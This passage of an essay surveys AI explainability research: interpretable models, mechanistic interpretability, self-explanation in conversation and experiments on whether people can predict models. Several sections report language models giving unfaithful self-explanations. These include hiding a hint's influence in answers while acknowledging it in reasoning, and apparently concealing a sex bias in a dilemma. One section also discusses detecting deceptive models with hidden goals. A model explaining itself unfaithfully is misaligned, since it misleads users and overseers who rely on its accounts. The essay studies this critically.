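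Lipton warns that machine explanations can mislead, as people's do. He notes that college admissions decisions supposedly based on "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Developers who optimise explanations to satisfy users may produce equally plausible and misleading ones, intentionally or not.

Hatherley and colleagues also mostly compare a black box with explanations to one without, whereas Rudin compares it to an interpretable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticises most of the literature on explaining black boxes for not considering whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and warns that explanations can give a black box unnecessary authority. If the small tree is as accurate as the network, the defence gives the bank no reason to keep the network. If no simple model is nearly as accurate, Rudin's criticisms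 don't by themselves show that people would be better off without any explanation.

### Studying a network's internal parts

Mechanistic interpretability, which Kästner and Crook recommend, is another option when no simple model can replace a network. Researchers take the trained network as it is and try to make it decomposable.

Kästner and Crook's detailed example is a study of the image classifier InceptionV1 by Chris Olah and colleagues. In this field, a feature is something recognisable that parts of a network respond to, such as a curve, and a circuit is a group of connected units that work together to detect it. The team found and tested a curve-detecting circuit as follows:

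1. They generated a picture for each unit in the early layers that made it respond as strongly as possible, and grouped the units by what the pictures showed.
2. They traced the connections back from the units that seemed to detect curves, and concluded that simple edge filters combine into lines and rough curves, which combine into finished curves.
3. They checked the units' responses to natural pictures, then to artificial curves with different colours and fillings. This ruled out the possibility that the units responded only to particular curved objects.
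4. One of them set the weights of a new network by hand, following the team's account of the circuit. Its responses closely matched those of the original.

The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe what it does in a few sentences.

Researchers also test such accounts by intervening in a running network. They switch a unit off, or replace its response with its response to a different input, and check whether the output changes as expected. Suppose a developer thinks one unit in the bank's network represents frequent job changes and lowers the score. If the developer is right, switching it off should raise the scores of people who change jobs often and leave other people's scores unchanged.

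Often a single unit responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features that are spread across many units. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the responses $a$ of a group of units as a sum of fixed patterns:

$$a \approx \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a pattern of responses across the units, and $c_i$ is the strength of that pattern for a particular input. Training keeps most strengths at zero for any one input, which is meant to make each pattern stand for one recognisable thing.

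The curve study is good evidence that people can understand the structure of part of a trained network, but weaker evidence that this understanding helps them predict the network's outputs. Someone who has studied the circuit can predict how it will respond to a curve in a new colour, but can't tell from the circuit alone whether InceptionV1 will classify a picture as a wolf or a husky, because that also depends on many later layers.

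### Whether mechanistic findings depend on examples too

Like local explanations, mechanistic findings may not hold far beyond the examples they are based on, because researchers often label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Suppose a unit in the bank's network responds to 10,000 applicants, and the 20 who activate it most strongly are all nurses. A developer who labels it "nurse" after looking at those 20 has seen only 0.2 per cent of the cases, and the unit may respond to anyone who works night shifts.

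Something similar happened with BERT, an early language model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks describes a 2021 study of the sentences that most strongly activated one of BERT's units. The researchers found a compelling pattern, but it vanished when they used a different collection of sentences. Olah's team guarded against this kind of mistake by testing its curve detectors on inputs that could have proved the label wrong.

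An attribution graph shows how features inside a language model contributed to its output for one prompt. Researchers can confirm by intervention that a feature mattered for that prompt, but the graph is still a local explanation, even though it describes internal features as well as words in the prompt. The model $g$, which returns $x$ up to 10 and $20 - x$ above it, shows what such a graph can miss. An engineer could build it as a tiny network:

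$$g(x) = x - 2\max(0,\, x - 10)$$

The network's only internal unit computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 4$ the unit returns zero, so switching it off doesn't change the output, and a graph of how the network computed that output would omit the unit. At $x = 14$ the unit returns 4 and lowers the output from 14 to 6.

Someone who reads the whole formula can see that the behaviour changes at 10 without trying any input above 10. This is an advantage over LIME, but it requires knowing about the units that were inactive in the examples. Nobody can inspect every unit in a large network, so researchers usually study those that were active in the cases they chose. According to the AI Frontiers essay, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months in 2023 identifying units involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they changed the task's format slightly, the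 units performed less well, which suggests that other parts of the model were also involved.

### Hendrycks's objection

Hendrycks thinks trying to explain large networks through their smallest parts is misguided. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and he expects the same of AI models, which also consist of huge numbers of parts with many weak connections. The parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes. If a paragraph could describe its behaviour, he argues, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

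Hendrycks adds that years of work have produced almost nothing of practical value. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. He notes that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so the organisation of the parts seems to matter more than any part alone.

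Kästner and Crook had already answered several of these worries in 2024. They agree that nobody could examine the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 one at a time. But similar structures recur within a network, so there is less to explain than the number of parameters suggests. InceptionV1, for example, has near-identical detectors for curves at different angles. They also think a partial or fairly abstract account can be useful. Networks are easier to study than brains because researchers know every weight and can run any experiment they like. Findings about one model may also carry over to others. Kästner and Crook admit that the work is expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

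Hendrycks's argument from size is convincing against the possibility of a short and complete explanation of a large model, but less convincing against partial findings. CLIP's tendency to classify an apple by the label stuck to it is the kind of unusual case he worries about, yet people can predict many such errors from one sentence about units that respond to both pictures and written words. He also cites an experiment in which saliency maps barely changed after researchers set some of a model's layers to random values, but saliency maps have more in common with LIME and SHAP than with the study of circuits.

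The disagreement is again partly about words. Hendrycks presents representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, while Kästner and Crook count it as a form of mechanistic interpretability. They all want researchers to look inside networks, and they differ mainly over how much detail to look for.

The result on harmful intent is harder to dismiss, because safety is one of the main reasons people give for doing this research. But the experiment tested whether features could be used to detect such intent, not whether knowing about them helps people predict what a model will do. Neither Hendrycks nor Kästner and Crook base their argument on an experiment that tests whether it helps. A researcher could do so by adapting Hase and Bansal's forward test, giving one group a description of a circuit along with the 16 examples and another group only the examples, then comparing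 how well the groups predict the network's outputs for new inputs.

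## The view that language models should explain themselves in conversation

People who want to understand a large language model can also ask it questions. Because it generates text in reply to text, it can produce a self-explanation, its own account of why it gave an answer. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring network with a language model that reads each application and replies "accept" or "refuse". The loan officer could ask why it refused an applicant, mention that he doesn't know what a debt ratio is, and ask whether a permanent job would have changed the decision.

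Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want researchers to develop explanation methods around conversations in which models explain themselves. They worry that people's understanding of language models will fall further behind what the models can do, and they think the models could help people keep up.

### Agentic interpretability

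"Agentic" here means that the model takes the initiative in helping the user understand it. The proposal has three components:

- Proactive assistance: the model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore, even if the user hasn't asked for them.
- Multi-turn interaction: the explanation develops over several exchanges, so the user can ask follow-up questions and clear up misunderstandings.
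- A mutual mental model: the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and chooses its explanations accordingly. This in turn helps the user form a better mental model of the model.

The model's picture of the user can be as simple as the earlier conversation, in which he said he didn't know a term, or it can be an explicit chart of what he has and hasn't understood. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture a model can only guess what the user needs, or write at great length in the hope of covering it. If the loan officer has wrongly concluded that the system never accepts self-employed applicants, he will get the same list of SHAP scores as anyone else. A good teacher would notice his mistake and show him a self-employed applicant whom the system accepted.

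Kim and colleagues contrast explanation through conversation with "inspective" methods, which open up the model and examine it. These methods usually produce a result that others can check, such as a set of highlighted pixels or a description of a circuit. Two developers can look at the same result and argue about it, but each user's conversation is different. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end of the conversation, like the minutes of a meeting.

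Proponents of this view imagine combining conversation with inspective methods rather than replacing them. Researchers might switch off parts of a network while asking the model about the effects, as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. This example and the others in their proposal are hypothetical.

### Teaching chess grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Their proposal builds on an experiment with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that even the best players lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They prepared the lessons in four steps:

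1. They searched for directions in the network's internal responses that corresponded to plans, meaning purposeful sequences of moves. To keep each direction simple, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values that met their conditions.
2. They kept only directions containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human games.
3. They kept only concepts that another AI program, with no prior knowledge of them, could learn from examples.
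4. They selected chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept well, and used them as puzzles.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. He then saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

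| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, and then retreated to that square. The grandmaster called this "clever" when he saw it. He had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and he solved two of the four new ones afterwards. Learning sometimes failed. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a new one afterwards.

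All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, because the final puzzles were new and the players were already among the best in the world. But no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between, so the second set may have been easier. The players may also have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play unnatural-looking moves.

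The grandmasters in the experiment learned from AlphaZero's moves alone, without conversation. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvres, then design puzzles for that weakness and answer the player's questions. Nobody knows yet whether this would teach players more than the moves alone.

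### Limits that the proposal concedes

A user learns only about the topics that come up in conversation and may never ask about the behaviour that matters most. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may sacrifice completeness for this reason. They also accept that it may be unsuitable for a model that deliberately deceives people, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as checking a model for hidden goals. In 2025 they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to use this period to catch up.

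They suggest that a long conversation could still expose a deceptive model, because the model would have to avoid contradicting itself. If researchers were changing the model's internal parts at the same time, its statements would also have to fit what the researchers observed. This second check depends on researchers being able to interpret those parts, and whether they can is disputed.

Explanations given in conversation are hard to evaluate because the user's replies help determine them. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". A researcher can show the same LIME explanation to a hundred people and compare their predictions, but if each of them talks to a model instead, they will all get different explanations. Kim and colleagues propose using language models in place of users during development, then testing whether real users can predict the model's behaviour or do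 their own tasks better.

Perhaps the most damaging concession Kim and colleagues make is that models can't explain why they behave as they do. For example, a model may handle long documents badly and be unable to tell the user. They compare this to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't explain its rules. They hope the user can work out the reasons with the model by posing hypothetical cases. But the loan officer would get most of his evidence from the model's own statements, so he needs to know roughly how reliable they are.

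### Whether self-explanations are faithful

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt language models' explanations of their own answers. First, a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. Second, asking for an explanation can change the answer. Third, models tend to agree with users and sometimes make things up, so they can produce a coherent justification that has little to do with the real cause of the answer.

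A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, a faithful explanation should mention the remark. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found faithfulness rates as low as 25 per cent for some types of hint.

These reasoning models write out their reasoning before they give the answer that users see. More recent results show that the two texts can differ greatly. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0 per cent of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8 and 5.3 per cent. A user who reads only the answer would almost never learn that the hint had played a part.

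The overall rates are less certain because they depend on who or what judges whether a text acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* reports a faithfulness rate of 69.7 per cent when a language model judged the texts and 82.6 per cent when a method based partly on fixed text patterns did.

Other tests remove the words listed as important in the explanation and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues think these tests are poorly suited to language models. A model may change its answer because a comma is missing or because its output varies between runs. It may also still classify a review as positive after every word that expresses a feeling is removed, though they note that this result could count as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

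### Predicting a model from its own explanations

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing whether self-explanations help people predict the model's behavior. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has given the reader an accurate mental model of the system, although the claim about birds is false.

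A language model can also give a sensible explanation that conflicts with its other answers. GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Muslim-majority countries do not commonly eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no.

Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. People, or in one of the two tasks GPT-4, then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. The main measure was

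$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{implied answers that match the model's actual answers}}{\text{all implied answers}}$$

On yes/no questions that required several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80 per cent. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make those explanations more informative about the model.

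Readers might have predicted just as well without the explanations, so a precision of 80 per cent does not show that the explanations helped. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a comparison with predictions made without explanations. They used the same set of yes/no questions and collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, all now old models. Their 28 participants, all student volunteers, saw only GPT-4's explanations.

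The study used 50 items, each with seven kinds of follow-up question. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up, first without the explanation and then with it. Language models generated three kinds of follow-up. The other four made a specific change to the original question, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds". One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and a follow-up was whether Oscars modified to match the pins' size, shape and weight could replace them.

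| Kind of follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Adds context | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaces a word | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changes a quantity or degree | 82% | 84% | +2 |

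Overall accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while participants' mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. According to the abstract, self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models, but this is too strong for the results with people. Accuracy rose for five kinds of question, stayed the same for one and fell for another. The percentage for each kind is based on 100 questions, so even the largest gain is only six more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Practice may also explain part of the gain, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The much larger increase in confidence suggests that people may feel they understand a model better when they can hardly predict it any better.

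Hong and Roth found much larger gains when language models made the predictions. Average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But these models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as wrong. In one condition, GPT-3.5 guessed on 44 per cent of the questions when it had no explanations and 77 per cent when it had them. Its overall accuracy rose from 36 to 66 per cent, mostly because it guessed more often, since its accuracy on the questions where it did guess rose only from 81 to 85 per cent.

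### Results with newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the most favourable evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They object that tests with hints depend on a model making mistakes and so will reveal less as models improve. They instead asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make decisions about cases from seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first decision. The cases in a pair mostly came from real records and differed in one or two features.

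If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ their accuracy with them, the measure is

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalized gain of 30 per cent. The normalized gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 points of accuracy. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger.

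This last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a language model has no access to the causes of its own decisions. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. A model could have such knowledge and still be unable to explain its decisions fully, which would fit gains of this size.

But the predictors were language models, and it is unclear whether people would benefit as much. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-3.5's predictions agreed with people's on only about 60 per cent of the questions, while random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. Chen and colleagues found better agreement between people and GPT-4, though on the narrower question of what an explanation implies.

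Mayne and colleagues class between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma.

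Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models generally hide the influence of traits such as sex, race and age, although this case looks like concealed bias. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the second person differed from the first in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers think models mainly have trouble putting complicated criteria into words.

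### How an unfaithful explanation can still help

A self-explanation can help people predict a model without describing how it reached its answer, because it may contain useful information about the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered questions about a passage of text. Its reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. A follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The language model used to predict the answer first predicted a date, but when given the reasoning, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The same fact would help anyone predict any model that answers accurately from the passage.

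Hong and Roth tested this by using one model's reasoning to predict both its own answers and those of other models. Llama 3's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for two other models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to models other than Llama 3.

They also found that step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for a justification written afterwards. A statement of which sentence in the passage had most influenced the answer, taken from a feature attribution method, added 10 to 17 points. On this task, an inspective method therefore did better than asking the model to justify its answer afterwards. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth's earlier study had found a clear difference between reasoning and later justifications,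 perhaps because their questions did not come with a passage that the reasoning could point to.

A false reason can also help the loan officer predict decisions when it usually leads to the same answer as the real one, as when the bank blames unstable employment but its model responds to low income. Whether it helps depends on how well he could predict without it. Believing the false reason might let him predict 85 of the next 100 decisions correctly, which is an improvement if he would otherwise have predicted 70 but a loss if he would have predicted 90.

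Some comments from participants in Hong and Roth's earlier study fit this account. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question, but misled participants when they contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the next answer. For example, one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

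The loan officer could discover such mistakes in conversation, which is why Chen and colleagues recommended testing self-explanations in dialogue. He could ask the bank's model whether it would accept an applicant with a secure job and a small salary. But its reply would be another self-explanation, and the model might repeat the rule it had already stated. He would learn more by submitting such an application in a new conversation and seeing what the model decides.

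## Whether explanations help people predict a system

After a few hundred applications, a loan officer can guess many of the bank's decisions even if nobody has ever explained one to him. An explanation is useful for prediction only if it helps people predict better than they could from experience alone.

### An early controlled test

In 2020 Hase and Bansal used their forward and counterfactual tests to check whether explanations help people predict a system. Thirty-two undergraduates, all with some training in computer science or statistics, took a total of 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers.

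The study tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME and anchors. The "decision boundary" method showed a few edits to the input that together would change the output. The "prototype" method used a network built to classify each new case by finding the stored example it most resembled, and showed users that example. The fifth kind combined the other four.

Before they saw explanations, users correctly predicted about 63 per cent of the outputs for movie reviews and 71 per cent for income records. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both cases. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell afterwards. It groups the answers by subject, then regroups the same answers by type of test.

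| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Combination | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of these changes met the usual standard for statistical significance, that chance alone would produce a change at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. They were LIME's gain of 11.25 points on the income records (p = .014) and the prototypes' gain of 9.53 points in the counterfactual test (p = .032).

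But the table contains 20 comparisons, and Hase and Bansal do not mention correcting for that number in their main text. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, two or more would still look significant about 26 per cent of the time. This figure is only a rough guide because every answer counts towards two columns, so the comparisons are not independent. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to .0025. Neither result would pass, even if one counted only the ten comparisons in one half of the table.

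The results also do not show that the other explanations don't work. The 95 per cent confidence interval for LIME on movie reviews runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are so wide.

Users rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system gave its output, but these ratings did not help to identify which explanations improved users' predictions. On the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, so there may be no relationship. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

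All five methods in the table show a gain in the counterfactual test, with a simple average of about 6 points, compared with 0.2 in the forward test. No single comparison establishes this pattern. Users could see the explanation while they made predictions in the counterfactual test, but in the forward test they had to remember 16 explained examples. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them alongside the input.

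In one item, for example, the model had classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had attributed the positive output mostly to those two words, so a user could infer that the output would probably stay positive. Three of six answers were right before users saw a LIME or prototype explanation, and five of six were right afterwards. A user who had read the same explanation earlier, among 15 others, might not have remembered it.

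### Reading the answer off the screen

A larger experiment directly tested what happens when people can no longer see the explanations. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 online participants to predict the outputs of models that classified incomes, wines and forest types. Each case had five features. One group never saw explanations. Another saw signed scores from LIME or SHAP, drawn as bars pointing towards one answer or the other. A third saw only how important each feature was, not its direction. In each session, after ten practice cases with feedback, the last two groups predicted the models' outputs for new cases both with and without the scores in view.

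| Subject | Never saw scores | Signed scores taken away | Signed scores in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4% | 79.7% | 85.8% |
| Wine | 61.3% | 66.7% | 83.8% |
| Forest | 58.0% | 56.6% | 94.7% |

The gains when people could see the scores are much larger than any Hase and Bansal found, but the task was much easier. People saw an explanation of the same case they had to predict, which Hase and Bansal deliberately avoided.

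People seem to have worked out the answer from the signed scores alone. In a preliminary study, 20 students thought aloud, and everyone who saw signed scores settled on adding up the bars on each side and choosing the side with the larger total. A loan officer could do the same. If income counts 30 points towards acceptance, savings count 5 and debt counts 20 against, he gets a total of 15 points in favour and predicts that the bank will accept. He would get the same answer with the names of the features covered up, so we would learn almost nothing about his mental model from his success.

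The explanation method may also matter. SHAP scores add up exactly, while LIME scores only approximate the output. The forest model was the only one explained with SHAP, and people predicted it best when they could see the scores. But the three subjects also differed in their data, and not all the models were of the same kind, so the difference in method is only a plausible explanation.

People's results without the scores are the better measure of what they had learned. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend that people trained with either kind of score did significantly better than those who had never seen any. Their statistical tests support this in only one of six comparisons, for unsigned scores on the wine data (69.1 against 61.3 per cent). The 11-point difference for signed scores on the income data is promising but did not reach significance. On the forest data, people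 who got almost everything right with the bars in view did no better than the untrained group once the bars were gone.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues explain the difference with a model of how people think. Without scores to add up, people recall similar past cases and go by what happened in those. The chance that a person predicts output $y$ for case $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{x' \text{ with output } y} S(x, x')}{\sum_{x'} S(x, x')}, \qquad S(x, x') = \frac{e^{-\alpha\, d(x, x')}}{\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

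where $x'$ is a remembered case, $d$ is how much it differs from the new one, $\alpha$ sets how much differences matter, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw it. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. If a loan officer remembers two acceptances with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and one refusal with a weight of 0.2, he has an 80 per cent chance of predicting acceptance. Someone who has spent the practice cases adding up bars may not have stored much that is useful for this.

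By this account, when the signed scores disappeared, people tried to reconstruct them from memory in 32 to 65 per cent of sessions, depending on the subject. In the rest, they relied on a few features they thought mattered. These figures depend on the fitted model, which generally matched people's answers better than ordinary machine-learning models did. When signed scores were shown, however, a small neural network did better on a measure that penalises complexity.

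People given unsigned scores, which leave out the direction of each feature's influence, tried several methods, some of them bad. One student decided that a wine was of one type if "Vinegar Taint" was more important than alcohol, whatever the actual amounts were. With unsigned scores, people correctly predicted 80.1 per cent of the outputs for income, but only 65.4 per cent for wine and 61.7 per cent for forest. Leaving out the direction therefore removed most of the benefit for wine and forest.

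### Learning a system from its outputs alone

If explanations often leave people with little lasting knowledge, one might expect people to do badly with no explanation at all. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that this depends on the algorithm. They propose that people will predict an algorithm accurately if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

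- It is available, meaning that the concept behind it comes readily to mind.
- It is compact, meaning that people can grasp it as a single idea.
- It is aligned, meaning that people and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way.

They registered their hypothesis beforehand and tested it on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X that one of the algorithms had ranked, with highly ranked posts at the top and very low-ranked ones at the bottom. Participants then answered practice questions about which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback after each answer, followed by more questions of the same kind without feedback. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked.

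The 25 algorithms covered every combination of the conditions. Some examples are:

| What the algorithm ranked highest | Condition it failed |
|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | None |
| Posts that a neural network rated as most toxic | None |
| Posts with the most first-person pronouns | Available |
| The best-written posts among those with many likes, the worst-written among the rest | Compact |
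| Posts with the most likes, after random noise was added to the counts | Aligned |

People predicted 85 per cent of the rankings correctly when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54 per cent when it failed at least one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was 79.6 per cent for the least predictable of the five algorithms that met every condition and 61.6 per cent for the most predictable of the other 20. Meeting only one or two of the conditions brought no statistically significant improvement.

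An algorithm's technical complexity affected people's ability to predict it much less than one might expect. People could predict a neural network's judgments of toxicity, but few noticed that a feed was simply counting words like "I" and "we". Replacing a network with a short formula will not make the system predictable if the formula uses something that nobody would think of. Popowski and colleagues also cite evidence that showing people how a model works can make them worse at predicting it.

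The 85 per cent figure comes from test pairs in which the two posts were far apart in the ranking. Predicting the order of two neighbouring posts would be harder. The wide gaps also let people predict the order correctly with the wrong theory of the algorithm. In the pairs used for the "most likes" algorithm, the post with more likes always had more replies, reposts and views, so someone who believed that the feed ranked posts by replies would have got every pair right. Ranking the least toxic posts first would have given the same order as ranking by writing quality in 85 per cent of pairs.

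Popowski and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the algorithm did. Those whose description was completely correct got 97.5 per cent of their predictions right, compared with 55 per cent for those whose description was completely wrong. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched the algorithm strongly or completely, and 125 of these had seen an algorithm that met all three conditions. With about 50 people per algorithm, those 125 were around half of the people who saw such an algorithm (the article gives 61 per cent, which does not seem to fit its own count). Many of the other participants had a mental model that was good enough for the test but might fail elsewhere.

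A more basic worry about alignment is that part of the theory is close to true by definition, since a person who has the right idea and applies it just as the algorithm does can hardly fail to predict the algorithm. The findings that people can recognise such an idea from examples, and that they so rarely recognise an unfamiliar one, are not trivial, though. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and they deliberately chose clear cases. Most real systems would be harder to classify. A stronger test would have people who did not know the hypothesis rate the algorithms first.

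### What this means for the criticism of single examples

People can sometimes learn how a system behaves in general from examples. Many participants in a study by Popowski and colleagues predicted new cases well after seeing only outputs. They had even less information than people who are given local explanations, which critics say don't indicate how widely they apply.

However, the examples worked by reminding people of something they already understood. People looking at a feed with the newest posts at the top already know what "new" means. Similarly, the students who concluded that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier was using snow to identify wolves could easily see the snow and already had a word for it.

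The algorithm that reversed its preference for well-written posts is more like the cases the critics describe. It changes direction at the median number of likes, much as the model $g$ does at 10. People could see posts from both sides of the median and got feedback on their practice answers, but they still predicted this algorithm little better than chance. This suggests that the critics understate the difficulty, since people may not discover that the behaviour changes even when they have examples from both sides.

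People also tend to see what they expect. Among participants whose feeds did not use likes, replies or similar counts, 44 per cent believed that their feeds did. More than 50 participants described changing their theory when a practice question contradicted it, usually by adding another feature. One ended up thinking that the algorithm had "something to do with" views, reposts, dates and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden. A theory like that is hard to refute because it hardly predicts anything. A loan officer might do the same and, after a year of surprising refusals, believe that the network uses income, debts, the job and sometimes the area.

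Whether the bank can rely on its loan officer to learn from past cases therefore depends on what the network has learned. He may work out the pattern without help if the network in effect ranks applicants by how easily they could afford the loan. But if it treats debt differently at every level of income, seeing more cases probably won't be enough.

Explanations might help with some of these failures more than others. One sentence would probably be enough to explain the feed that counted pronouns, since anyone can apply that rule once they know it. No explanation would help people predict random noise. An algorithm that combines many unrelated things is difficult to explain, because a full explanation is as hard to grasp as the algorithm and a short one leaves out part of what it does. These are reasonable guesses from the theory, but the experiment did not test them, because no participant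 saw an explanation.

### Why the same explanation helps some people and not others

An explanation also has to suit what its reader can do. Han, Balepur and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They used Whisper to translate spoken French into written English, which a separate program then used to answer a question. The 45 participants could keep each translated sentence or replace it with a professional translation.

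A correct answer earned 12 points if the participant replaced nothing, 9 if she replaced one sentence out of four, and 6 if she replaced two. Replacing every sentence earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost her 6 points. In 11 of the 16 passages, a translation error would lead to a wrong answer unless the participant replaced the faulty sentence. To score well, she had to anticipate where Whisper had made errors. This tests prediction only indirectly, because she also had to judge which errors mattered.

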